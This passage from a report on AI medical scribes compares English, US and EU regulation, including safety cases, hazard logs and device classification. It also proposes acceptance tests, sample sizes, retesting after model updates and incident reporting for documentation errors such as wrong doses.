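England relies less on a single purchase decision. Two standards apply to health software there, whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 covers the supplier, and DCB0160 covers the hospital or practice that uses the product. Under both, a clinical safety officer oversees the work and the organisation writes a **safety case**, an evidence-based argument that the product is safe enough for a particular use.

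The safety case draws on a **hazard log**, which lists the ways the product could harm patients. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a page of requirements for suppliers, expects the log to follow each hazard from its detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring. An invented entry for the ramipril error might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The note gives the wrong dose of a drug |
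| Possible causes | Misheard speech, an outdated medication list, an error by the language model |
| Possible harm | A colleague renews the prescription at twice the dose |
| Supplier's control | The screen shows the patient's own words beside every dose |
| Control left to the practice | The doctor compares every dose with the transcript |
| Evidence that the controls work | Results of a test with planted errors |
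| Monitoring | Monthly audit of signed notes against transcripts |

According to the NHS's AI and Digital Regulations Service, a hospital has the right to see the supplier's safety case report, including any controls the supplier has transferred to the hospital. Those controls deserve the closest reading. If the supplier relies mainly on clinicians' review of the note to catch wrong doses, the safety case depends on how well that review works, so the hospital should ask how many wrong doses reviewers catch.

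NHS England also expects a data protection impact assessment, registration as a medical device where the law requires it, and monitoring data that the organisation collects and analyses independently of the manufacturer. Pilots are subject to the same requirements and may last no more than four months.

This system is better than Ontario's because it gives named people continuing duties after the purchase, but it has gaps. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that the standards do not adequately address technologies such as AI and ambient voice products. The current versions date from 2018, and care organisations need only "have regard to" them. Recent changes in the law would allow a revised version to bind both care organisations and suppliers.

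The national list of suppliers has a weakness similar to Ontario's. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. In the official notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, suppliers were asked to submit a video showing what their products can do. A hospital that treats the list as proof of safety would make the same mistake as an Ontario doctor who relied on the approved list there.

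### Why a summary may count as a medical device

The Auditor General praised England for directing hospitals to AI scribes registered as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class. Two months later, British regulators changed the position.

The argument for regulating summaries is that they involve judgement. A transcript reproduces what people said and can be checked line by line against the audio, whereas summarising involves selecting what matters. Leaving out the patient's dizziness in effect treats a possible side effect of ramipril as unimportant, which is a clinical decision even if nobody intended it as one. NHS England originally reasoned this way and considered generative summaries likely to be medical devices. NHS Scotland went further in July 2025 and, as Atiku reports, expected scribes that summarise to be at least Class I and often Class II.

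*Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a review of products on sale in November 2025, found 118 AI scribes marketed to British clinicians. Only nine explicitly claimed Class I medical device status.

Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, set a different boundary on 29 July 2026. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), whether a product is a medical device depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose. A scribe that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device in England, Scotland or Wales. The same applies to one that drafts a discharge summary from existing records, or suggests codes for conditions that someone named aloud. NHS England has since aligned its guidance with this position.

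Small changes can turn the same scribe into a device:

- It offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses or treatments, even if a warning on the screen tells users not to rely on them.
- Its advertising claims that it "guides diagnosis", even if it only summarises.
- It files notes and orders tests without a clinician's review.

The scribe in the telephone case would not be a medical device if it wrote only what the patient and doctor said, but it probably would be if it added "consider stopping ramipril" because of the potassium result. If clinicians use a scribe's output as decisive information for a diagnosis, the scribe falls into Class IIa, which requires certification by an independent body.

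The MHRA's approach is workable because a manufacturer can tell in advance which rules apply. But it sorts products by purpose, and a wrong dose is just as dangerous in a purely administrative product. "Not a medical device" therefore means device law does not apply, and buyers should not take it as a finding that the notes are accurate.

### The position of the US regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Under US law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions:

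1. It does not analyse medical images or certain other signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

The fourth condition gives vendors a legal reason to provide links to source evidence.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the 6 January text, highlights an example in which the FDA may choose not to enforce device rules against software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a proposed summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation. A clinician must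 remain involved, and the recommendation must rest on well-accepted sources.

The FDA earlier signalled that it regards some clinical documentation tools as administrative support, so an AI scribe that only writes up a telephone call is probably outside its regulation. Covington finds it unclear how the agency views the full range of documentation tools, and notes that the guidance never addresses AI directly.

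Software that reads the scan itself remains a device, as Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute confirmed in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. One such product, Aidoc's First Read, drafts preliminary report text from chest X-rays and leaves final approval to a radiologist. The FDA has given it a "breakthrough" designation, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*. The designation gives a product closer contact with the FDA during development and priority review, but does not permit the company to sell it.

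### Which report-drafting systems the EU AI Act covers

According to Orrick, the 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A medical device with AI generally counts as high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it.

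The Act does not mention AI scribes, so the classifications below are inferences from its general rules.

| System | Likely position | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe that only transcribes and summarises for review | Probably not high-risk | None |
| Scribe that suggests diagnoses or treatments | Probably high-risk, as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Software that drafts an imaging report from the scan | High-risk, as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
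| Software that writes up emergency patients and ranks them by urgency | Probably high-risk, because emergency triage is on the list | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that drafts quality reports on past care | Probably not high-risk | None |

The first row is the least certain because it assumes that EU authorities will treat plain summaries much as the MHRA does, which they are not obliged to do.

The amendment also narrowed the term "safety component", which matters when a manufacturer builds a drafting tool into a regulated product such as a scanner. A function that serves only efficiency or convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people's health. A vendor might call report drafting a convenience, but a hospital could reply that a wrong report can delay treatment.

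Under the Act, providers of systems that generate text must mark it as AI-generated in a form that software can detect, regardless of the system's risk class. The grace period for older products ended on 2 December 2026. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing. A scribe that composes a new note from speech seems to do more than that, so European buyers can reasonably ask vendors how they mark their drafts.

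### Five tests with a pass condition

Classification and paperwork do not show whether the safeguards work in the buyer's own clinic. The tests below are a proposal for checking this, not a legal standard. Most use mock consultations, in which an actor plays the patient. This protects real patients and means the testers know what was actually said.

| Safeguard | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
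| Provenance | Pick one value or finding at random from each of 300 notes and follow its link | Every link leads to evidence that supports the statement |
| Audit log | Give an investigator the logs of one mock consultation and nothing else | The investigator correctly identifies the model version, its inputs, the first draft, every change and the signer |
| Sign-off | Plant errors in drafts and count how many doctors sign | The number stays within a limit set beforehand |
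| Consent | Have one mock patient refuse the scribe and another withdraw halfway | No audio exists from after the refusal, the note doesn't claim consent, and the visit is as long and thorough as usual |
| Deletion | Record a mock call, wait for the deletion date and search for it | No copy turns up, while a recording under legal hold is still there |

To test whether values in the notes can be traced to the transcripts, the buyer should choose the sample, because a vendor could pick notes that it knows are good. The sample should contain one item from each note, since several errors in one note often have the same cause, and it should include negative findings such as "no ankle swelling" as well as numbers. Links from a note to its transcript don't show what the note left out, so testers should also pick a symptom or drug from each transcript and look for it in the note.

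**Reconstructing a report.** Suppose the draft note from a mock call lists ramipril 5 mg, and the doctor corrects it to 2.5 mg before signing. An investigator who was not involved should be able to find both doses and the time of the change without asking anyone. They should also be able to list other notes that the same model version drafted. This test is worth repeating after the short-term logs have expired, because a lawsuit would probably come after that.

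To check whether doctors catch errors, a tester alters the draft after a mock consultation, for example by doubling a dose, inserting an examination or deleting a symptom. Doctors should know when the testing period is, but not which drafts have been altered. A technical block must stop the altered notes from reaching a pharmacy or a real patient's file. The results should not go to the doctors' managers, because the test would then measure how carefully doctors work when their jobs depend on it, not how carefully they normally work.

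To test what happens when a patient refuses consent, the tester follows the whole visit, from the receptionist's explanation to the finished note. Someone then asks the vendor for a list of all recordings from that hour. This would show whether the scribe starts recording before the patient answers, and whether a template inserts "patient consented" regardless of the answer.

A vendor's certificate that it has deleted data is also self-attestation. If the actor says an unusual phrase during the call, testers can later search for it in transcripts, logs and a restored backup. The contract has to give them access to the vendor's systems and require the vendor to arrange access to its model provider's systems. An empty search shows only that the phrase is not in the places they searched.

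### How many trials are enough

A scribe that passes a few trials may still fail often. If a system fails at a rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For two trials, this gives 78%. A product that fails 78% of the time has a 22% chance of passing each trial, so its chance of passing both is 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5%.

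| Trials, all without failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For larger samples with no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. To show a failure rate below 1%, a buyer needs 299 trials with no failures or 473 with one.

Ontario's two recordings were therefore too few to establish that a scribe was accurate, though they were enough to reveal that one was inaccurate. A product that makes mistakes in 1% of notes has only a 2% chance of making any in two notes, yet all 20 products made mistakes. Every vendor received the same two conversations, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the products fail in ordinary consultations, but they were reason enough to investigate further before approval.

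An overall result can also hide a problem in a small group. If 300 trials without a failure include only 15 patients with a particular accent, the failure rate for that group could still be as high as 18%. NHS England advises buyers to confirm that a scribe works for patients with different accents. Ontario asked vendors to describe their controls against bias but did not ask for test results.

It is unrealistic to expect doctors to catch every planted error, since the physicians who answered patient messages missed about two thirds of the flawed drafts. The practice can instead set a limit based on the harm it will tolerate. If it accepts a wrong dose in at most 1 in 100 signed notes, and 3 in 100 drafts contain one, doctors may miss no more than a third of the wrong doses. To show this at 95% confidence with 60 planted errors, they can miss at most 13. Missing 20 would be exactly a third,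 but a group whose true miss rate was well above a third could also miss only 20 by luck. The 60 errors should be spread over many doctors so that one careless or very careful reader can't decide the outcome.

### Repeating the tests after an update

A test that finds no errors in 300 notes is evidence only about the version of the system that wrote them. A new language model may fix one type of mistake and introduce another, and the old results would not show this. Atiku reports that testers at an NHS digital centre in south-west England found errors in summaries from every product they tried. They also found that suppliers' accuracy was "not consistent over time", because suppliers regularly update the underlying algorithms.

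An update can also change a product's legal status. A scribe that starts to suggest next steps may become a medical device, so the MHRA expects manufacturers to reassess their products with every change. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to health service leaders, asks boards to secure contractual rights to audit the supplier and manage changes, "including at AI model update milestones".

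With monthly updates, repeating the full 300-note test each time would take 600 hours a year at ten minutes a note. A quicker method is to keep a library of recorded mock consultations with known correct answers and run it through the old and new versions. Because no real patients are involved, the practice can keep these recordings indefinitely. It should run each recording several times, since the output can vary, and not share the library with the vendor, who might tune the product to it. The full test is justified if the new version does worse or adds a function. Even without the full test, the practice needs to check a smaller sample of real notes, because actors speak more clearly than many patients do.

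The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the British government, published its recommendations in September. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, it concluded that current approaches suit products that can be assessed at a single point in time, whereas AI products may change rapidly. The government has yet to respond.

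### Reporting errors found after sign-off

Some errors will get past every test, and finding them helps only if someone who can act on them is told. In Britain, few seem to be reported. The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, through which anyone can report problems with medicines and medical devices, received five reports about ambient voice products in the 12 months to the start of May 2026, according to the health service magazine HSJ (2026). They concerned incorrect information, failures to save files, and consent. Yet Fox and colleagues' census found a serious error in nearly a third of AI-drafted notes, and about two fifths of the GPs in one survey used a scribe.

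Part of the explanation was that the reporting website recognised only three of the 23 suppliers on NHS England's list when HSJ searched for them. The MHRA then added the others. Experts also blamed lack of awareness and the effort of filling in a report. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* announces an investigation by HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, which has found signs that routes for reporting AI incidents are not yet mature. HSSIB expects to publish its findings in summer 2027.

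Manufacturers of medical devices must report serious incidents to the MHRA. Under the new device rules, a scribe that only summarises is no longer a device, so its maker doesn't have this duty. NHS England directs concerns about devices to Yellow Card, and all safety concerns to local incident systems that feed a national database. A doctor who finds a wrong dose should not have to work out which category the software belongs to. The practice can determine this when it buys the scribe, and give staff a single form.

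Staff also need to know what to report. Atiku found that guidance on AI scribes rarely specifies when an omission, a fabrication or a repeated correction becomes a reportable incident. A sensible minimum is to report any signed note that contains a wrong medicine, dose, allergy or diagnosis, describes an examination that never took place, or omits a symptom that could have changed treatment. Reporting only the errors that caused harm would miss most of the warnings, because many errors do no damage until someone acts on them.

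For the ramipril note, the order of steps matters:

1. The practice confirms what the patient is taking, corrects the note and the prescription, and tells the patient and everyone who received the wrong dose.
2. It suspends deletion of the recording, transcript, drafts and logs, including the vendor's copies.
3. It files an incident report with the model version, the event identifier, the wrong text, the correct text and the consequences.
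4. It sends the vendor the details needed to find the cause, without more patient data than necessary.
5. It searches for other notes that the same version drafted and checks their doses, starting with patients on high-risk drugs.

If the cause is that M-7 takes doses from old medication lists, other practices will have the same problem without knowing it. Only the vendor knows who all its customers are, so the contract should require the vendor to warn them within a fixed time.
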